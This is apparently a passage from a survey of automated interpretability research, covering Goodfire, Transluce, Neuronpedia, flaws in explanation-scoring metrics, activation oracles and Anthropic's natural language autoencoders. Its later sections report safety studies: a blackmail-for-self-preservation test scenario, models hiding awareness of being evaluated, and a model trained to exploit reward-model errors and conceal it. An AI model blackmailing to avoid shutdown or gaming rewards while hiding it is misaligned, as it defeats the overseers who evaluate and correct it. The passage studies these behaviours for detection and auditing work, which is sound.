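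In Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Ho said the company aimed to make neural networks "easy to understand, design, and fix from the inside out". Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers read and change a model's internal features. The Arc Institute, an early partner, used Goodfire's tools to look for biological concepts in Evo 2, a model trained on DNA.

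A later Goodfire product, Silico, includes an agent that plans and runs experiments on a customer's model. Goodfire first built Silico for its own researchers. It is a commercial descendant of the interpretability agents that began with FIND and MAIA, though customers also use it to train and debug models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* gives the price as $1,000 per user per month for enterprise customers and says that projects staffed by Goodfire's own engineers can easily cost over a million dollars.

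Paying customers will notice if a repair to their model does not work, which is a test that academic groups often lack. But a repair can work even if the explanation behind it is incomplete. If suppressing a feature stops a model from making up facts, the customer may not care whether the feature also does something else. Customers may also want their results kept private, so other researchers learn less from the work.

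Goodfire sells tools for understanding neural networks, so it has a financial interest in the claim that people can understand them. In 2026, its researchers argued that neurons are easier to interpret than most of the field had believed. Nick Cammarata's essay is the best-known statement of that view. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that the essay drew both praise and skepticism. Goodfire's financial interest makes replication by outsiders more valuable, though it is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

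### The OpenAI team after 2023

Cammarata coauthored OpenAI's 2023 paper and is the clearest link between that project and Goodfire. Goodfire described him in its seed announcement as a leading researcher formerly at OpenAI, and by 2026 he was on its staff.

Two other coauthors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike moved to Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The paper on GPT-4's 16 million features came out in June 2024. Leo Gao was its lead author, and Sutskever and Leike were coauthors.

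OpenAI later tried to regain some of this expertise by buying Goodfire. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI staff were investigating why the company's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. They considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire turned the offer down, reportedly because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

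### EleutherAI and Neuronpedia

EleutherAI is older than both new organizations. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started it in 2020 as an online chat group to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. Gao later joined OpenAI. EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute in 2023, with donations from technology companies such as Stability AI and Hugging Face. Nora Belrose led the interpretability team that released the explanation pipeline in 2024.

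The institute also trained models for other researchers to study. It released its Pythia models with their training data and 154 saved versions of each model from different points in training. Cunningham and colleagues used Pythia for their early work on sparse autoencoders. An academic group could hardly have done the same work on GPT-4, because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to the model's weights or activations.

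Neuronpedia began in 2023 as a game in which players wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons. Johnny Lin then turned it into a reference site for sparse autoencoder features. He runs it through Decode Research, a nonprofit he set up with Joseph Bloom, whose software many researchers use to train and analyze sparse autoencoders. Grants from philanthropic funds and Anthropic have helped pay for the site. In 2025 Lin made its code public, so other groups can run their own copies.

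The main argument for shared infrastructure is that it avoids duplicated work, since thousands of people can use a dictionary that one group has paid to train. It also makes claims easier to check, because a skeptic can test a published explanation directly. The main weakness is that the site can host only what others choose to release, so its coverage is best for small open models.

### Work inside the large laboratories

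The large AI companies can study models whose weights nobody else can access. Outsiders could read about features of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 but could not repeat the experiments on the same models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope avoided this problem because it covered models whose weights were already public.

Fellowships let some outsiders work with researchers at these organizations. Anthropic's program pays fellows for several months and gives them mentors and computing power. In 2025, its fellows worked with Decode Research on open-source tools for tracing how features influence one another, and Neuronpedia hosted an interface for the results. Goodfire also has a fellowship, and Transluce takes on researchers through MATS. These programs give young researchers better tools and supervision than they might find elsewhere, but the host organization influences which questions they study.

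A more direct form of access began in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Transluce, Goodfire and two other groups that would work inside the company. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read many transcripts, some of OpenAI's unpublished alignment evaluations, and the models' full chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it answers).

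Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed from the report, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. In return, Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. An OpenAI Foundation oversight committee will receive the full version of the report.

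The assignment is to judge how well OpenAI's evaluations capture behavior such as deception, and the published terms do not mention activations. Goodfire's assignment is closer to automated interpretability. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers use its platform to analyze the internals of models, mainly to monitor and debug training. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some.

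Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the help with interpretability but argues that the whole program falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. At least in this first phase, the group explicitly assigned to study internals reports mainly to OpenAI, while the group whose stated purpose is public oversight mostly studies evaluations and behavior.

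Fully open models avoid these restrictions. In September 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit that publishes its training data and methods as well as its models, described how Goodfire had traced unwanted behavior in one of those models to individual training examples. Anyone with enough computing power could check such a result. Findings on open models may not carry over to the most capable closed ones. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this doubt about Goodfire's work on neurons, because outsiders do not know the closed models' architectures, but expects at least some of the work to transfer.

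### The Oxford agenda

In January 2026, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Fazl Barez that proposed another standard for explanations. The agenda argues that an explanation is good if it helps an expert notice that the model has made a mistake. The expert doesn't need to know anything about neural networks. An explanation that persuades people to trust a wrong answer fails, even if they find it satisfying.

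His main example is a family doctor who uses a model for diagnosis. The model suggests iron deficiency, and the doctor asks why. The system reports that the model linked the patient's fatigue to a condition common in that age group. The doctor knows that this patient belongs to a group in which the usual assumption doesn't hold, and says so. An interpretability agent then does the following:

1. It turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about which internal components hold the faulty assumption.
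2. It uses interpretability tools to locate those components.
3. It compares several ways of editing the model and predicts the side effects of each.
4. It applies the best edit permanently.
5. It checks the result and reports what changed, including any harm to other cases.

Barez contrasts his proposed system with systems such as Transluce's Predictive Concept Decoders, which learn from large amounts of data to answer questions about a model's activations. Those systems improve with more training data, while his would improve with more expert corrections. He considers the two approaches complementary and suggests that a trained decoder could write the first draft of an explanation.

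The agenda requires that an explanation be useful to a person and that an edit based on it fix the problem, two requirements that earlier work had usually kept separate. This is more demanding than predicting activations, because a vague phrase such as "medical terms" could score well in a detection test without helping a doctor. However, whether experts catch errors depends on their knowledge as well as on the explanation. The agenda proposes eight research questions and a set of experiments, but does not describe a finished system.

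Its second medical example shows why permanent edits are risky. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The agenda treats jet lag as the more likely diagnosis and suggests steering the model's features that way. But jet lag does not cause shortness of breath, and after a long flight that symptom can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, which is an emergency. Even if the explanation of the model's features were accurate, the edit would make the model more dangerous for later patients. Barez's plan includes checks for side effects, but those checks would need a reliable source of correct diagnoses other than the expert who asked for the change.

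## 2025 to 2026: the explanations and their scores are put to the test

By 2025 researchers routinely used the automated score. SAEBench, a public benchmark released that year, scores sparse autoencoders on a form of detection as well as on practical tasks. Researchers also used such scores to compare whole architectures. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, October 2026) presented a small language model, trained on children's stories, in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. GPT-4o-mini described 100 random neurons from the passages that activated them most, then used each description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate the neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicts text equally well and 50% for guessing.

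A gap that large is probably meaningful, but how to interpret it depends on the score. In their October 2025 survey, Feldhus and Kopf sort methods for evaluating explanations into five families.

| Family | What researchers check |
|---|---|
| Predictive simulation | Whether a model can predict activations from the explanation |
| Input-based | Whether inputs that fit the explanation activate the feature |
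| Output-based | Whether changing the feature changes the output as the explanation implies |
| Semantic similarity | How close the explanation is in meaning to other texts |
| Human evaluation | Whether people find it correct and readable |

Their survey lists ten studies that correlated simulated activations with real ones and only three that steered the model. Huang and colleagues were the first to audit such scores, in 2023. From 2025, several groups audited them in different ways, and most found problems.

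### Explanations that miss the effect on the output

Most explainers were given only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active on sentences about business competition and, when strengthened, makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would be hard to guess from either alone.

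They tried two cheap ways of describing the output side. One takes the direction $v_f$ that the feature adds to the model's activations and computes

$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens that the feature promotes most directly. The other method raises the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. Either way, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description. The first method takes a single matrix multiplication, while finding activating text means running the model on a large dataset.

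To test whether a description matched a feature's effect on the output, the researchers strengthened the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two other random features. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, a task where guessing would be right 33% of the time. For residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right for 49.2% of descriptions based on activating text, 56.5% of those based on $w$ and 54.9% of those based on token changes.

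Some of that advantage was to be expected, since a description written from the tokens a feature promotes should match text full of those tokens. The input-side result is more convincing. A description passed that test if five sentences written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral ones. Descriptions written from activating text passed about 57% of the time, and giving the explainer the promoted tokens as well raised this to 67%. The test is lenient, though. The description "the word stop" would pass for a feature that activates only on "don't stop" if one of the five sentences happened to contain that phrase.

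The promoted tokens also helped the group find inputs for "dead" features, which had never activated on the text in Neuronpedia's records. Prompts built from these tokens activated 576 of 1,850 dead features. For 73% of the 576, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough. A feature that responds to such an odd input may not activate on ordinary text, but the results show that whether a feature counts as "dead" depends partly on the dataset.

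In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (January 2026), Liu and Deng classified features without using text or explainers. They counted a feature as "semantic" if the ten tokens it promotes most had similar spellings and similar internal representations, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that qualified promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B qualified.

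The percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, so they don't show that three quarters of features have no meaning. Liu and Deng set each of the three cut-offs so that half of the features in one chosen layer would pass. Whatever the features in that layer were like, 12.5% would pass all three criteria if the criteria were unrelated, and 50% would if they were identical. A feature for sarcasm would also fail, despite having a meaning, because sarcasm has no vocabulary of its own.

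Their causal test is stronger evidence. They set semantic features to zero on text that activated them, and measured how much the model's score for each feature's top token changed. When they paired each semantic feature with a comparable non-semantic one, the semantic feature produced the larger change in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with coherent output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. Output tokens are therefore of little use for explaining features in early layers, many of which seem to detect particular input tokens instead.

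### High scores for untrained networks

For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights and on the trained versions. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the models ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote the explanations. Explanations of features from the random models got scores similar to those for the trained models.

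This fits what Bricken and colleagues had found with shuffled weights in 2023. A random network still turns different tokens into different activations, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for "bank" and another for "river", both easy to describe. A high average score therefore doesn't show that training produced the features or that the model computes anything interesting with them.

The sparse transformer allows a more direct check on a dictionary, because its neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one feed-forward layer, with as many features as the layer has neurons and as many active at once. The cosine similarity between each neuron's output vector and the closest feature averaged 0.465, where 1 would be a perfect match. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output, reached 0.709.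 So even when a correct dictionary exists, a sparse autoencoder may recover it only roughly, and good explanation scores would not reveal this.

### Sanity checks for the metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues asked whether the formulas behind the scores could detect a bad explanation. Their example is a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a perfect recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67. A researcher who measured only recall or only precision could therefore choose the wrong label.

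They turned this into two tests of 18 metrics. Each test starts with a correct explanation and the list of inputs that fit it. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, as if the explanation were too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both tests. The table shows how often the scores of some metrics fell, averaged over several vision and language models.

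| Metric | Where researchers used it | Fell when too narrow | Fell when too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Ratings of top images | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Correlation on top-and-random inputs | OpenAI's 2023 score | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Balanced accuracy | Detection and fuzzing | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Mean activation difference | SASC, CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | The 2023 audit | 93.7% | 99.8% |
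| Correlation on random inputs | Later vision studies | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Only five metrics passed both tests: correlation on a uniform sample, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occur because features are rarely active. If a feature is active in 1 of 1,000 passages, and its explanation fits that passage and one other, precision is only 50%. But the explanation is right for the active passage and for 998 of the 999 inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995, almost the same as for a perfect explanation. Its correlation is about 0.71, compared with 1 for a perfect explanation.

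Passing these tests is a minimum requirement, because a metric counts as falling if it drops by just 0.001. But the metrics that passed also did better on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the output layer of a classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues measured how consistently each metric scored correct labels above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation on all inputs reached 0.88, while the top-and-random version reached 0.66.

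The results also weaken the evidence from CoSy, the 2024 test in which an image generator draws pictures from a description. Both of its metrics failed the missing-labels test because nobody checks which of the ordinary pictures also fit the description. If a neuron responds to all cats, the description "black cat" will do well even though it is too narrow, because every generated picture activates the neuron. CoSy's results are still useful for catching descriptions that are too broad.

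### Cheaper human ratings

Crowd workers could supply the missing labels, but Oikarinen and colleagues estimated that labeling every image in a validation set for one description, with three raters per image, would cost about $600. A random sample would be cheaper but might be useless for rare concepts. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

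They used importance sampling instead, which shows raters the most informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. The estimated correlation is

$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a_i\,\bar c_i$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $x_i$ and $\bar c_i$ is the raters' label, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ratio divides the image's probability under uniform sampling, $p$, by its probability under the new scheme, $q$. An image that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts for a tenth as much. To choose $q$, the group used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to guess where the concept appears. This needed about 30 times fewer labels for the same accuracy.

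Raters also made mistakes on about 13% of images, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two of three raters report it, Bayes' rule gives only a 6% chance that it is really there. If all three report it, the chance is 75%. Under a simple majority vote, both cases would count as certain. Using Bayes' rule to weight the answers cut the number of ratings by about another factor of five, and the cost of the whole study fell from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

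Linear Explanations, a method that fits concepts to a neuron's activations across all images, including weak activations, produced the best descriptions. It beat MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments. However, the study used SigLIP in its sampling, which may have favored Linear Explanations because one version of the method uses SigLIP to label images. *Beyond Top Activations*, the version of the study published in 2026, attributes the unreliability of earlier ratings partly to their focus on the highest activations.

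### Answers hidden in the test data

A score is evidence for an explanation only if the scorer needs the explanation to get the answers right. Chen (October 2026) showed in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that, on some widely used test data, the scorer can get the answers right without the explanation.

Chen examined the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The active passages are 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation usually falls on the ninth token. The inactive passages have marks at arbitrary positions, which almost never include the ninth token. Answering "right marks" whenever the ninth token is marked, without reading the explanation, gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations.

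Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them using what was probably the right version of the code. If the marks in the inactive passages were at purely random positions, the rule would score 0.880, which is not a clear win. But the inactive passages have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 in the active passages, and a rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969 regardless of their positions.

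Other pipelines have different flaws. EleutherAI's current code always marks the 25th token of an inactive passage. It also reuses passages, so the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test passages for each feature. OpenAI's 2023 files list each neuron's five top-activating passages first. Predicting activity on every token of those five passages, and nowhere else, gives a correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. SAEBench also centers its passages, but it shows them without marks, so the marking rules don't work there.

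None of this proves that the scorers used the hidden cues. GPT-4 never saw the order of OpenAI's files. Among the Neuronpedia items Chen checked, the position of the marks pointed to the wrong answer in only 16 for each scorer, and in those items the language models usually gave the correct answer. Chen also used a commercial model called Jev to score 49 features on both the stored passages and new ones cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, but the ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73. The new passages were also longer, so the hidden cue may not explain the whole drop.

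The published rankings may therefore be roughly right even though a score means little by itself. As a control, Chen gave Jev explanations of other features. Its score on the new passages fell to 0.013, so it had been using the text of the explanations. Chen recommends cutting passages at random positions and reporting, next to every result, the best score possible without the explanation.

### Where the process fails

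In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues built a visual tool for judging whether a bad explanation comes from the feature or the explainer. Three interpretability researchers used it to diagnose 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, each with explanations from three language models. Each researcher assigned a final category to about 90 to 110 features by hand, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest.

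By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had a good explanation. The explainers had missed a pattern in only 5% to 9%. Another 43% to 46% were active on text with nothing obvious in common. If that is right, better explainers would not help much, and the dictionaries need improvement.

The percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues compared the diagnoses with reference labels that one of them had made with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's only 0.23 to 0.29. Still, all three researchers found that incoherent features were the main problem. Sorting features by their scores alone hid this because it classed 58% of the incoherent features as well explained, though a stricter cut-off would have reduced that share.

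Some problems were visible only when the researchers compared features. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which had a feature of its own. Each explanation was accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary. The order in which people looked at the evidence also affected their judgments. One researcher read the explanations before the passages and later reversed three judgments.

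### Near misses, several descriptions or none

By late 2026 researchers increasingly wanted explanations to survive close counterexamples, such as "bus stop" for a feature that is active on "don't stop". Anthropic had included such passages in 2023, but the cheaper pipelines that followed mostly relied on random passages. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a LessWrong post, includes "break testing" in its definition of a correct explanation, which must account for most of a feature's activations in one or two sentences and hold up on edge cases and weaker activations. SAGE's agents already revised explanations after failed predictions, but the cost makes this hard to do for millions of features.

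Another fix was to allow several descriptions per neuron. PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues, sorts the passages that activate a neuron into groups by meaning and describes each group separately, as NeuronScope later did. But each added description makes it easier to cover whatever activates the neuron, so researchers still need to test whether the whole set is too broad.

In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that written explanations make it hard to separate the quality of a feature from the quality of the explainer. In one of their tests, a language model is given several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. If it can, the activating passages probably have something in common. This is a better way to compare dictionaries, but it doesn't show whether a particular feature's label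 is correct. A feature for single words in a random network might well pass too.

Researchers, notably Feldhus and Kopf, also asked for more causal tests. A convincing explanation would have to predict both the feature's activity on inputs that almost match it and the effect of changing that activity. Few published explanations have undergone both tests.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

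A feature can also have a good explanation but little practical use. In 2025 Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoders and linear probes detect harmful requests. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights trained on labeled examples of the property researchers want to detect. The probes did better, a result that Feldhus and Kopf cite as part of a wider critique of sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team then gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

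Defenders of sparse autoencoders replied that this was the wrong test, because a probe can only find what somebody has already thought to label, while a sparse autoencoder might reveal something nobody was looking for. That seems right, and the AuditBench model with a hidden bias against AI regulation is a small example, since sparse autoencoders helped the agent find the bias. But three other tools did better on that model, so the defenders still need a case in which sparse autoencoders find something that simpler methods miss.

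## 2024 to 2026: models trained to put activations into words

An explainer that reads passages has to infer from the text what a neuron or feature represents. From 2024, researchers tried giving a language model the activation itself and having it describe what the activation contains. In this line of work, an activation is the whole list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Most of the new explanations covered one such list, whereas each of OpenAI's 2023 explanations covered one neuron on all inputs. By 2026, a leading standard for an explanation was whether it contained enough information to rebuild the activation.

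### Prompting a model to read its own activations

The first methods needed no training. Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) and SelfIE (Haozhe Chen and colleagues), both from 2024, copy an activation from one run of a model into a second run, where the prompt leads the model to describe the activation in words. A Patchscopes prompt can be a simple pattern such as "cat → cat; hello → hello; ?". The researcher replaces the activation at the question mark with one from another text, and the model completes the pattern with a word for the inserted activation. In SelfIE, the activation takes the place of a user's message, and the model's reply begins with an offer to summarize the message.

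In ordinary use, models never receive middle-layer activations in place of words, so these prompts are unreliable. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that a copy of a model not trained for the task wrote nonsense when given activations this way. They describe training a model for the task as substantially more effective.

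### Training on questions with known answers

In late 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. The training answers are based on the prompt that produced the activations. In one example, a user asks an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The researchers record activations from the conversation and train a second model to answer "In what ways does the assistant engage the user?" from the activations alone. One test was whether the trained model could uncover a hidden system prompt.

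Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. They added more training tasks, including one that needs no labels, in which the oracle reconstructs the text around an activation. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* reports that more supervised tasks gave better results. In one test, an oracle had to name a word that the subject model was hiding. The activation enters the oracle in place of a token, so the two models must use vectors of the same length, as *weight oracles notes* explains.

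Transluce's predictive concept decoders add a step between the activation and the answer. An encoder turns the activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list alone, so researchers can check which concepts the decoder could have used. Transluce tested the decoders on tasks such as detecting jailbreaks and secret hints in a prompt.

Li and colleagues trained models to explain their own computations, using the results of earlier interpretability methods as the correct answers. The models learned to describe features, predict the effects of swapping activations, and identify which input words influenced an output. A model was generally better at explaining its own computations than another model was at explaining them, even when the other model was more capable.

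All of these trained methods need a source of correct answers, which limits what they can cover. The wording of a question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles on the LatentQA data, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented a reason about memorable brand names.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

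In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. An NLA rebuilds an activation, as a sparse autoencoder does, but from English text instead of dictionary features. Its verbalizer is a copy of the subject model that receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. Its reconstructor is a copy of the subject model's first $l$ layers, where $l$ is the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs a reconstruction of the activation.

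Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first gave both parts a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the point where each one ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The main training then repeated the following steps:

1. The verbalizer reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. In the versions for open models, it writes a group of different descriptions.
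2. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with a high reward, based on $-\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2$.
4. Ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's output closer to $h$.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. The penalty measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start.

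The group measured progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|_2^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstructor's error is 0.24, the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

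These models take a lot of compute to train and run. For Gemma 3 27B, raising the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, so the group usually described only a sample.

### Tests on three Claude models

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They tested them in five settings where they could anticipate what an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three models, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The Opus 4.6 NLA did best on four of the five tests, although its FVE was lower than that of the Haiku NLAs. This suggests that a higher FVE does not always mean a more informative text, but the comparison is loose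 because the subject models differ.

The group acknowledged that a language model would probably do well on all five tests just by reading the original input. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addressed this by testing for facts that a model may pick up from a text but not report, such as the native language of someone writing in English. The open model Qwen3-8B tried to identify such facts either from the text or from NLA descriptions of four to eight of its activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the question. This is good evidence that the descriptions can provide information beyond what a model reports from the text alone.

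NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples in the data.

### Why a close reconstruction can come from a false text

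The reward depends only on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, so a false statement can raise it. Suppose a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty but names no king. A description that wrongly says the passage mentions a particular Joseon king still points the reconstructor toward Korea, history and royal courts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many such errors. The NLAs' rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

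The two parts could also develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The group checked the finished NLAs for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

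They also deleted single claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Two rules of thumb worked better for that purpose. Claims about a passage's general theme were more often true than specific details, and claims that appeared at several neighboring tokens were more often true than claims that appeared once.

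These checks cover claims about the input, which anyone can compare with the text. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model is planning or believes, and these can't be checked against the text, so the group used causal tests. In one test, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA description at the line break mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The second line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time.

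In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would be rewarded. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced more odd numbers than adding a random direction. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the answer. But the behavior was fragile, and the group could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

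A description can also leave things out. If the belief "this is a test" accounts for 1% of the variance in an activation, omitting it lowers FVE by at most about 0.01. A text may also be enough to identify an activation without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the retrieval result mostly confirmed that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

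### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized safety tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test, but an NLA description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

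To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model read their NLA descriptions. A transcript counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned being in an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

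The rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. If the grader wrongly flagged only one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware, since $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested, apparently because the sample often left out the relevant sentence. The group recommends using the percentages only for comparisons.

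The comparisons came out as expected, so the descriptions do track something real. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Strengthening the model's internal representation of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and weakening it lowered the rate. However, the grader also counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format", which name a well-known benchmark. A model can recognize the style of a benchmark question without concluding that someone is testing it, and these experiments don't fully separate these possibilities.

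### The auditing benchmark

In a more practical test, the group gave NLAs to an auditing agent investigating a version of Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Anthropic had first trained this model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. It had then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The agent succeeded if it found the root cause, that the model had learned about these errors and was exploiting them.

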